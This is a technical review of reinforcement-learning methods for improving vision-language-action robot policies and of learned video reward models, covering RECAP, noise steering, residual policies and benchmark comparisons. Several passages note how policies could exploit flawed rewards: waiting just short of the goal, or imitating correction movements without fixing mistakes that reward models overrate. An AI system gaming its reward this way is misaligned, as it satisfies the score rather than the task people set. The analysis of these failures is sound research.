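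A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Developers train it to imitate people who operate robots by remote control, sometimes using tens of thousands of hours of recordings. It can attempt many tasks, but its small errors compound, and imitation alone cannot make it better than the people it copied. In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed that training with outcome labels and occasional corrections could more than double the number of shirts a robot folded, or espressos it made, in an hour. Systems published in 2026 need fewer labels or corrections, though people still define success and much else.

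### Reweighting what the policy already does

Further training can also damage a pretrained policy. A critic's early estimates are unreliable, and a policy that follows them freely may lose skills it learned from demonstrations. Many methods therefore penalise the new policy π for moving away from the original one, called the reference policy π_ref. For a single decision with reward r(a), the objective is

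E[ r(a) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The KL term measures how far π is from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over actions sampled from π, and β sets how heavily this difference is penalized. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic is the special case where the reference policy picks every action equally often.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

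π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( r(a)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a robot picks up a shirt by the sleeve 80% of the time and by the shoulder 20% of the time. Only the shoulder grip leads to a good fold, so it gets a reward of 1 and the sleeve grip gets 0. With β = 1, the sleeve grip keeps its weight of 0.8 and the shoulder grip's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54. Dividing by the total weight gives the shoulder grip a probability of 40%. That probability would be 93% with β = 0.25 and 22% with β = 10.

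If the reference policy never picks the shirt up by the hem, that grip has a weight of zero, and no reward can raise it. The formula only changes how often the policy does things it already does, so it helps only if the policy sometimes does the right thing.

For a task with many decisions, the advantage replaces the reward in the exponent. The advantage of an action is how much better the episode goes after that action than it usually does from the same state. A single label at the end of an episode does not give the advantage of each action, so the robot needs a value function to estimate it.

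### From one label to a judgement of each action

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗₀.₆*, describe Physical Intelligence's method, called RECAP (reinforcement learning with experience and corrections via advantage-conditioned policies). A two-armed robot with three cameras attempts a task, and a person labels each episode as a success or a failure. The reward at step t is then

- 0 at the last step, if the episode succeeded
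- −C_fail at the last step, if it failed
- −1 at every other step

A successful episode's return is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so faster successes score higher. The large constant C_fail makes failed episodes score low. A program can compute the return from the label and a clock, without finding the shirt in the image.

The value function is a separate network that predicts the return from the images and the instruction. Amin and colleagues divide returns by each task's maximum episode length, so that values lie between −1 and 0, and split this range into 201 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and training uses cross-entropy to raise the probability of the bin that contains the recorded episode's return. The value is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the network assigns a 70% probability to a return near −0.3 and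 30% to one near −1, the value is about −0.51.

This value function learns from how recorded episodes ended, whereas the critics in earlier sections learned partly from their own estimates at the next step. It therefore predicts how well the people and earlier policies in the dataset would do from a given state, which may differ from how well the newest policy would do. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because the method is simple and proved reliable.

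During fine-tuning, they estimate the advantage of an action by looking 50 steps ahead:

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts, before scaling, that a half-folded shirt needs 4,000 more steps. If it predicts 3,950 after 50 steps, the robot is on schedule and the advantage is 0. If it predicts 3,850, the robot is 100 steps ahead and the advantage is +100. If an arm swings up and crumples the shirt, the prediction might rise to 4,600, and the advantage would be −650. In one recorded episode, the robot made such a mistake but recovered and succeeded, and the value function still gave the mistake a negative advantage.

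### Telling the policy which actions were good

Many VLAs generate actions by flow matching, which starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into a short sequence of movements. PPO needs the probability of each action under the policy, which is hard to compute with flow matching. RECAP avoids needing this probability by adding a text label to the policy's input. If an action's advantage exceeds a threshold, its training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, given these labels. When the robot performs a task, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

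Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

π(a | positive) = π_ref(a) · p(positive | a) / p(positive)

This again reweights the reference policy, but each action's weight is now its chance of turning out better than the threshold, instead of an exponential. In the shirt example, suppose the sleeve grip turns out better than the threshold 25% of the time and the shoulder grip 90%. Conditioning on better-than-threshold actions raises the shoulder grip's probability from 20% to 47%.

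Amin and colleagues leave the words out of 30% of the training examples, so the same network also learns the reference policy. They can then strengthen the effect by raising the ratio of the two policies to a power. Squaring the ratio would give the shoulder grip a probability of 76%. High powers push actions to the extremes of what the policy has learned and can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so the researchers rely mainly on the threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive.

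The best way to attach labels to actions is still unclear. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compares labeling whole episodes with labeling each short sequence of actions. For policies conditioned on the label, whole-episode labels worked better in five of six settings, by 2 to 3.5 percentage points in three of them. When labels were instead used to filter the data, short-sequence labels usually worked better. *DistAL* (2026) keeps RECAP's conditioning but trains the value function on a reward computed from distances between image features.

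### What a correction is worth

An expert can take over to correct the robot while it works, as in HIL-SERL, but RECAP marks every action in a correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the episode and that even experts correct inconsistently. They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while the robot's own attempts teach it details such as speed. They used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, because it is hard to correct a robot that works almost as fast as the operator.

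A rescue also makes the episode's label ambiguous. If the robot drops a cup and a person picks it up, the episode may end in success, and a value function trained on that outcome could overrate the moment before the drop. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the outcome label only to the parts of an episode that the current policy executed. On three physical tasks with two arms, success rose from 36% after ordinary fine-tuning to 92%, from 44% to 88%, and from 12% to 38%. Those gains come from the whole method, which also changes how the policy uses advantages.

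### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues first trained both networks on all their demonstrations, which covered many tasks and robots, and then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of one task before it began practicing. After each round of practice, they retrained both networks from the pretrained versions, which kept errors from building up over rounds. A round took about 200 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours.

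The table compares the final policies with that starting point. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour. The diverse laundry policy trained on 11 kinds of item, but the measurements use button-up shirts, which are among the hardest items.

| Task | Time limit | Practice episodes | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Two rounds of 300 without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
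| Fold diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | Two rounds of 600 without corrections and 360 with | Throughput about doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |

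Much of the gain in throughput must have come from much shorter episodes. If success at making espresso rose from 80% to 90%, for instance, that alone would raise throughput by only 12.5%. This is consistent with the reward, which still distinguishes fast successes from slow ones when failures are rare and the outcome label alone provides little information.

The box policy's throughput fell after the first round, then rose in the second. The final success rate was at least 90% on every task except diverse laundry. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The company ran these tests itself, and each policy practised and was tested in the same setting, so the results provide little evidence of how well the gains would carry over to a different kitchen or factory.

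Two comparisons on the T-shirt task help explain the result. Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same robot data using PPO and a method that copies actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. Neither improved much on the starting policy. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and weighted copying produced slow policies. The test was generous to both methods, because the data included episodes from policies that RECAP had already improved. In a second version of the study, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) trained only on demonstrations and corrections, leaving out the robot's uncorrected practice. The policy did worse, so the gains did not come only from extra human guidance.

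### Removing one bad habit

A separate experiment redefined success as folding an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. Each episode started with the shirt laid out in a way that often led the original policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

The people who labelled the episodes only had to apply a stricter rule, so no one had to write a program that finds a collar. But the experiment used one shirt and one starting position, and it needed 1,200 episodes to fix one fault. The paper is also inconsistent about human corrections. Its main text attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning without them, but its appendix lists about 1,000 episodes without corrections and 658 with them. The result shows that relabelling can remove a habit, but it is unclear whether the labels alone did so.

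### Steering the noise

RECAP retrains a network with almost five billion parameters. A cheaper approach leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network that influences its output. DSRL, which Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this through the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions. *LoRN* (2026) describes the frozen policy as a function

a = F(o, z)

where o is the observation and z is the noise, normally drawn from a bell curve. Once z is fixed, so is the action. DSRL trains an actor to choose z. As *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026) explains, soft actor-critic treats the noise as its action and the frozen VLA as part of the robot's surroundings.

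In a simplified example, the shirt-folding policy depends on a single noise value and uses the shoulder grip whenever that value is above 0.84, which happens 20% of the time. The actor only has to learn to pick values above 0.84, not how to grip a shirt.

Large policies use far more noise values than small ones, and the length of a random noise vector varies less as the number of values grows. *LoRN* reports a variation of about 13% for a small policy with 28 noise values and 0.1% for a video-based one with 506,880. The large policy is therefore trained only on noise vectors within a very narrow range of lengths, and it may produce unpredictable actions if the actor chooses noise outside that range.

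*Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains from learning only the noise distribution. With the smaller of two demonstration sets, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 77.0% for the SmolVLA policy and from 40.4% to 71.2% for π₀.₅, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The improved rates are the highest points on each learning curve, so they probably overstate what a user would get by deciding in advance when to stop training.

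### Adding a correction to each action

Noise steering cannot produce an action that the frozen policy has no way to generate. A residual policy can, because it adds a small correction to each action:

a = a_VLA + αΔa

The VLA outputs an action a_VLA, a small network outputs a correction Δa, and α limits the size of the correction. Training often starts with corrections of zero, so the robot initially behaves as it would with the VLA alone. The policy can learn movements slightly outside the VLA's range, but it cannot discover a completely different way to do the task.

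In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) use residual policies to produce training data for the VLA itself. For each task, they first fill a buffer with the frozen VLA's successful episodes, then train a residual policy on equal amounts of this data and new experience, as RLPD does with demonstrations. Next, they record new episodes in which the VLA acts alone for a random number of steps before the residual policy starts adjusting its actions. Finally, they train the VLA to imitate these recordings, which gives one network the skills of many task-specific policies.

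The random handover matters because an expert that always starts well rarely has to recover. The VLA's first steps often leave the robot in a slightly awkward position, so the recording includes the expert's recovery. Imitating these episodes raised average success on three sets of simulated tasks from 93.4% to 97.2% for one VLA and from 91.8% to 99.2% for another. Xiao and colleagues also report 100% success on tasks with physical arms, including an hour of repeatedly inserting and unplugging a graphics processor without a human reset. But in simulation, performance dropped at the start of residual training because the corrections first led the robot away from behaviour that worked, and a similar drop on a physical robot could break something.

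### Practising what fails

Two systems from 2026 are designed to focus practice where the VLA is weak. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, which chooses among eight tasks arranged in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. One task can start where another ends, so a person rarely has to reset the scene. A vision-language model (VLM), a pretrained network that takes images and text as input and produces text, identifies which tasks are possible and judges each result from photographs taken before and after the attempt.

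FIND weights each task by one minus its recent success rate. If the robot closes the drawer in 90% of attempts and hangs up a mug in 30%, it practises with the mug seven times as often. This rule would give the most practice to a task the robot always fails, even though the robot can't learn from success labels that are all failures. FIND avoids this problem by assuming that the VLA already has some ability on every task.

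The residual policy applies a correction only when its critics predict that it will help. Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people who did not supply the training labels. In one six-hour run of 456 episodes, a person had to rearrange the objects 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. FIND used no human labels during practice, but it did use 400 demonstrations beforehand.

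For long tasks, *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels single steps instead of whole episodes. Its system, PARTS, uses a frozen VLA for the reliable steps and trains a separate residual policy for each difficult one, using a success label for that step. If a robot completes three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, it finishes the whole task about 11% of the time, but it gets a positive label in 30 to 40% of its attempts at a difficult step.

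A single-armed robot's success rate at unplugging a cable from one router and inserting it into another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes of practice. On a two-armed robot sorting Lego bricks, the share sorted in time rose from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes. The bricks were smaller than those in the demonstrations, so the VLA often didn't close the gripper far enough to hold them. The residual policy corrected only the gripper's closure. Reweighting handles this kind of fault badly because the original policy rarely or never took the right action.

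The hardest task was to put two earbuds into a charging case and close it. Su and colleagues report that complete-task success on the two-armed robot rose from 32% to 61%, but these figures seem to average the earbud success rate with the share of Lego bricks sorted. If so, earbud success rose from about 10% to 40%, which matches their statement that it quadrupled. With 20 test episodes per method, that means two successes became eight, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

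Su and colleagues also gave three other methods the same amount of robot practice. DSRL and a method that hands control to a small policy once per episode did not improve significantly on the starting policy on average. EXPO-FT, which Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) developed and which also updates the VLA, ended up performing worse than the starting policy and sometimes damaged existing skills, such as unplugging the cable. The comparison supports concentrating practice on weak steps, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank at their best. EXPO-FT normally receives human corrections, which Su and colleagues withheld, and tens of minutes is a short time to learn a whole task from one label per episode.

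### What people still choose

RECAP's reward looks almost free of engineering, but its failure penalty expresses a preference. With no penalty, a robot that dropped the cup after 50 steps would score −50, far better than one that made an espresso in 5,000. A larger penalty fixes this and also sets the trade-off between speed and reliability. Suppose a careful method takes 5,000 steps and fails 5% of the time, while a fast one takes 3,000 and fails 15% of the time. Their average costs are

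5,000 + 0.05 C_fail and 3,000 + 0.15 C_fail

The careful method is better only if the failure penalty, C_fail, is above 20,000. At 50 steps a second, that means treating a failure as worse than 400 seconds of extra work. Because C_fail is constant, a spilled coffee and a badly placed cup also get the same penalty if the labeller counts both as failures.

The time limit also affects the label. Most failures in box assembly occurred because the robot ran out of time, so a longer limit would have raised the reported success rate without any change in the robot. The advantage threshold can also be set to favor speed. For T-shirts and shorts, the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, so Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data counted as positive. They say their threshold, value bins and treatment of corrections worked well in practice but may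 not be the best choices.

PARTS and FIND remove some of this work but require people to do other work. In PARTS, a person specifies when each difficult step begins, what counts as success, and which movements the residual policy may change and by how much. Coding agents then write the programs that check success, and people review the programs' decisions. In the earbud task, a person still checked every label because a vision-language model could not reliably tell a seated earbud from one resting on the case. In FIND, people chose the eight tasks and defined which scenes allow each one.

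## Can one general model judge any robot task from video?

A general reward model scores a video of a robot against a written instruction, even for tasks that were not in its training data. It could replace the people who labelled episodes for RECAP or checked every earbud for PARTS. Two models from early 2026, RoboReward and Robometer, have supplied the reward for physical robot arms learning new tasks. In the best result, an arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene.

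Current models rank finished attempts fairly well but are worse at following an attempt as it happens. They can also give a high score to a robot that moved the wrong object. Much of the evidence for each model comes from tests that its own developers ran.

### Comparing images with words

The first general rewards used CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. It has an image encoder e and a text encoder h, which give a picture and a matching caption similar codes. The reward for image s under instruction l can then be the cosine similarity of the two codes:

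r(s, l) = e(s) · h(l) / ( ‖e(s)‖ ‖h(l)‖ )

A reward is called zero-shot when nobody collects data for the task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that build on CLIP or later models. (A different Liang and colleagues developed Robometer.) According to the survey, VLM-RM uses the similarity between image and text directly as the reward. RoboCLIP scores an episode by its similarity to a demonstration. LIV, a successor to VIP, aligns language with goal images, so a sentence can replace the picture of the goal.

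An instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster" mostly names objects, and those objects are in view from the start. Suppose the similarity between the image and the instruction is 0.26 with the mug beside the coaster and 0.28 with the mug on it. A shadow or a different arm position could easily change the score by as much. An early method called ZSRM compares the image with descriptions of both success and failure, which should cancel some of what the two descriptions have in common.

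### Asking for a percentage

A vision-language model can also answer questions about a video, and two methods use its answers without training it further. Generative Value Learning (GVL) shows the model the frames of an episode and asks how complete the task is in each one. GVL shuffles the frames first, because if they came in order, the model could answer 10%, 20%, 30% without examining them. TOPReward asks whether the robot completes the task and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true" as the reward.

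Liang and colleagues tested both methods against Robometer and found them poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. *D&A* (2026) attributes this to confirmation bias: many prompts imply that the robot succeeds, so the model reports progress that never happened. In its method, the model describes the events and defines complete success before scoring the video against a rubric. The paper reports that this matches or surpasses specially trained reward models. If other groups confirm the result, training on robot video may matter less as general models improve.

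### Manufacturing failures

The main obstacle to training a reward model on robot video is that few of the videos show failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, consists largely of demonstrations recorded for imitation learning, which gave people no reason to keep bad ones. *TimeRewarder* (2025) points out that a reward model trained only on successes will inevitably have to score behaviour unlike its training data during reinforcement learning, and may then overrate failures or underrate successes.

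ReWiND creates examples of failure by playing part of a successful video backwards. If an arm lifts a cup and the video then reverses, the cup appears to go back down, and the progress label falls. ReWiND also marks the position of only the first frame, so the network cannot infer progress from the frame number. Because a rewound video still shows the right object, the network can learn from it to recognize lost progress, but not a robot picking up the wrong cup.

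Lee and colleagues instead keep the video and change the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video counts as a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, and as a failure for an instruction to clean the pot. They describe this as the inverse of hindsight relabelling, which turns failures into successes. They also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points to create examples of unfinished tasks.

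Every example gets a score for the state at the end of the video:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet
- 5: all requirements are met

Language models do most of the relabelling. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, describes the video and plans instructions for which the video would score 1, 2, 3 or 4. A second model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks them and rejects sets that do not fit the rubric. This takes too long during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues trained smaller models on the results. The full training set of 45,072 examples also includes RoboArena, a collection of real policy trials that people had scored for progress. The two RoboReward models have 4 and 8 billion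 parameters and are based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

Training on artificial failures made the smaller model's scores much more accurate. Its scores were off by 0.845 points on average when it trained on all the data, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind of artificial failure. On RoboArena alone, the error stayed near 0.8 in all three cases. The real failures in RoboArena were enough for that one type of robot, but what the model learned from them did not carry over to other types.

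### Twenty-two models on one test

Lee and colleagues then compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. They measured each model's mean absolute error, the average gap between its scores and the correct ones. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google developed for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906.

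The averages combine widely different errors on individual datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one dataset and 1.394 on another, in which a two-armed robot handled towels. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one dataset, at 0.395, but an error of 1.491 on another. Someone with a new robot can't tell from the overall ranking how accurate a model will be on that robot.

The test may also favour RoboReward and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini helped to create and filter the artificial failures, and the one person who checked each test example could see its reasons for accepting the score. GPT-5 mini finished ahead of GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2, which is surprising for a smaller model. On RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini lost its lead over the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with an error of 0.862 against 0.847. RoboReward 8B still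 did better than both, at 0.768, though its training had included other RoboArena episodes. The ranking also stops at models from December 2025, so it is weak evidence of how today's general models would do.

### Does a more accurate score train a better policy?

Before building the dataset, Lee and colleagues compared different kinds of reward on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to predict success or failure, another to predict continuous progress, and a third to predict progress on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used DSRL, the noise-steering method from the previous section, to train policies on each reward. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success signal did significantly worse.

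They do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success is the largest possible error on a binary scale, but an error of only one point on a scale from 1 to 5. The finding applies only to learned signals. Correct success labels from a person, as in RECAP, don't have this problem.

In the same simulation, lower reward-model error correlated with better policies (r = 0.83), and differences in error accounted for about 69% of the variation in policy success. But the reward models were mostly checkpoints of one network at different stages of training. Two networks with the same average error can make different mistakes, and a policy may reach one network's mistakes more easily than the other's.

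Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a WidowX arm, starting from one that rarely succeeded. For comparison, a person gave the rewards in some runs, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 episodes. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Pull open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
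| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task, ten successes against two, is unlikely to be luck. With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and the human reward is less certain. The two scenes were not in RoboReward's training data, but that data did include 3,826 examples from a collection recorded with WidowX arms, the same type of robot used in these tests.

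Gemini made mistakes that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that missed the handle and left the drawer shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks while the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first video, it identified the objects correctly but reported a grasp and a pull that had not happened. They suggest that it filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

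### Learning from attempts that nobody has scored

RoboReward needs a score for every training video. For a successful demonstration, a program can assume that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1. A failed attempt may advance, stall and slip back, so a person has to label its progress by hand. Robometer avoids this labeling by learning from the automatic comparisons described earlier.

Liang and colleagues collected over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated episodes. They trained a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters to make three predictions, each with its own loss:

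L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss, L_pref, is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the better of two videos. Each video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

The progress loss, L_prog, applies to the first video when its progress is known. In a successful episode, the target for frame t of T is t/T, so the sixth of eight frames has a target of 0.75. Like RECAP's value function, the model predicts probabilities for a set of bins, and it uses ten. The success loss, L_succ, trains the model to output 1 for the final frame of a success and 0 for the other frames, with extra weight on the rarer final frames. Progress and success estimates use only the frames seen so far, so the model can also score a robot during an episode.

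Liang and colleagues pair successful videos with failures and with partly reversed copies, in which the progress targets fall during the reversed part. They also pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for only one. The video that matches the instruction counts as the better one, and the other gets a progress target of zero at every frame.

### Why a clock would score perfectly

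The usual test of a progress model is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between the model's scores and the order of the frames in a successful video. It is 1 if later frames always score higher and 0 if the two are unrelated. The original measure uses only the order of the scores, while Liang and colleagues compute an ordinary correlation with time. A low VOC shows that a model can't track progress even in a successful attempt.

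A high VOC shows much less. A program that ignored the images and returned the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. A correct model can even score lower. Suppose a robot drops an object, picks it up again and succeeds, and its true progress over six frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. A model that reported exactly these values would have a correlation of 0.74 with time. Successful videos also don't show the wrong objects and half-finished tasks that a reward model has to score during training.

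Liang and colleagues therefore also compared attempts of different quality at the same task, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

Random ranking gives about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model ranks 82% of pairs correctly. The table gives both measures on videos that Liang and colleagues collected in six new scenes at three institutions.

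| Model | VOC on successes | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The second-to-last row shows that Robometer's advantage doesn't come only from having more data.

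An experiment with parts of the method removed shows more clearly what VOC misses. A version that learned only from progress labels had a VOC of 0.93 but a τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons, without any failed attempts, raised τ to 0.54, and then adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.32 over the two changes. VOC stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so someone who looked only at VOC would have concluded that neither change mattered.

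On another dataset of successes and failures, a version of Qwen3-VL trained on that dataset had a higher VOC than Robometer, which had not trained on it (0.727 against 0.652). But its τ was lower (0.102 against 0.436). Robometer's τ rose to about 0.8 after training on the same data, so a laboratory that has recordings of its own robot's failures may gain a lot by training on them.

### Robometer as a reward on real arms

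Liang and colleagues used DSRL to improve π₀, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, on a physical arm. Robometer supplied the reward and determined when an episode had succeeded. On a one-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% within 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward in place of Robometer, success reached 55%. On a two-stage task, where the reward model also triggered the move to the second stage, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

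The two-stage result is stronger evidence for Robometer than the result on the easier task, where the gap of 17 successes to 11 could be due to chance. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage, because its developers trained it to score completed episodes, not to supply a reward during them. Liang and colleagues used its 4B version, which had done slightly better than the 8B version in their own ranking test but worse in Lee and colleagues' test.

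RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. In a comparison in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot told to put an onion in a pot put an egg there instead and left the onion on the table. The two versions of RoboReward scored this 4 and 5 out of 5. Relabelled instructions should have taught them to give it a 1, so the training evidently did not cover every such mistake. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem with Robometer, which ranked wrong-object failures above successes in a drawer task that a later section examines.

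Robometer also detects failures without further training. On 100 episodes from seven tasks, including 70 failures, it reached an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. F1 is high only if a detector finds most failures and raises few false alarms. Liang and colleagues say that the model may miss rare kinds of failure, and that it can't recognise a weak grip or too much force until the effects are visible.

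### Large Reward Models

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, return to learning from successful videos alone. They take 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode, from start to finish, and label them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They use these frames to train three separate versions of Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress, another predicts whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

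They trained π₀.₅ with PPO, using each version as the reward, on simulated tasks that the reward models had not been trained on. The policy's initial success rate was 55.6%. The progress reward raised it to 58.9%, and the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%. Under the same conditions, an untrained Qwen3-VL that only judged whether the task was complete raised it to 57.6%, and Robometer raised it to 57.4%. RoboReward 8B and TOPReward lowered the success rate to 53.4% and 51.1%, respectively.

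These differences are too small to rank the leading models. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward and tested it with five random seeds, so their error bars of one to two points do not include variation between training runs. Even the true reward added only five points, which left little room for differences between methods. A model trained without examples of failure did about as well as Robometer, but this may be because a policy that starts at 56% rarely behaves in ways that such a model misjudges.

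Adding the three rewards together did worse, at 55.3%, than using any one of them alone. Comparing two frames takes about seven seconds because the model first writes a short explanation, while estimating progress takes 0.36 seconds. Specialised training raised the accuracy of the version that checks for completion only from 69.2% to 69.4%.

Wu and colleagues reward the policy at each step with its current progress score, not the increase in that score. In principle, a policy could get more reward by waiting just short of the goal than by finishing, like the simulated arm that kept holding its brick. They do not report such behaviour. Using progress as the potential in a shaped reward, as described in the first section, would remove the incentive.

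In their physical experiments, they used the scores only to select data. For each of four tasks, an imitation policy made 60 attempts. The progress model scored frames from each attempt, and a program discarded the poor attempts, shortened some and duplicated the best before the policy trained on the remaining data. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Imitation policy | Data selected by untrained Qwen3-VL | Data selected by Large Reward Model |
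|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained model improved all four policies, whereas the untrained one made two of them worse. But a person could have sorted 60 videos by hand in well under an hour, and Wu and colleagues did not test how well that would work. The policy also did not practise against the score, so it had no chance to exploit it.

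### Who ran the comparisons

In each of the comparisons below, the developers of one model ran the test and their own model came first.

| What the test measured | Developers' model | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on scores from 1 to 5 | RoboReward 8B: 0.665 | GPT-5 mini: 0.691 |
| Ranking of attempts (τ) | Robometer: 0.64 | RoboReward 4B: 0.50 |
| Policy success in simulation | Large Reward Models: 58.9% | Untrained Qwen3-VL: 57.6% |

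The results may still be right. Developers naturally choose tests that measure what they set out to improve, and they know best how to set up their own model. Wu and colleagues, who developed neither Robometer nor RoboReward, also found Robometer better, so at least that ranking is consistent.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested Robometer on about 10,000 episodes from each of four sets of simulated tasks. Robometer's success judgements were almost perfect on one set, which the paper attributes to similar examples in the training data. They were less accurate on two others and poor on the fourth, even though the training data included episodes from the same simulator.

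### Following an attempt as it happens

Newer benchmarks focus on what VOC leaves out. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses test videos of 35 tasks for two-armed robots. Some show a robot that makes a mistake and then carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. Models that scored well on forward progress often did poorly when the task went backwards. In some cases, a model's estimate of progress rose while a video played in reverse, or recovered after a failed correction. A policy trained on such estimates could learn to make the movements of a correction without fixing the mistake.

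*FLORA* (2026) describes a reward model with a nearly perfect VOC of 0.996 on new scenes, but says that this score does not show whether the model can detect failures. In a separate test, the model detected 53.3% of the steps at which a robot was failing, compared with at most 11.7% for any other model tested. However, it also marked about 11% of normal steps as failures. If one step in ten were a failure, about two in three of its alarms would be false.

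Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. They looked for cases where the usual signs of success are misleading, such as a robot that moves without having any effect, puts an object in the wrong place, or completes a step and later undoes it. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select training data. But their scores during an attempt followed the sequence of movements more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at noticing lost progress.

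Some errors come from missing information. If the instruction is to press a button three times, a single image can't show how many presses are left. *ProgressCompass* (2026) found that progress models' estimates were far off in such cases even when the models received the whole history. Their error fell by 77 to 82% when they were explicitly given the relevant context, so the main difficulty was finding that context. The paper uses general vision-language models to find it, without retraining the reward model.

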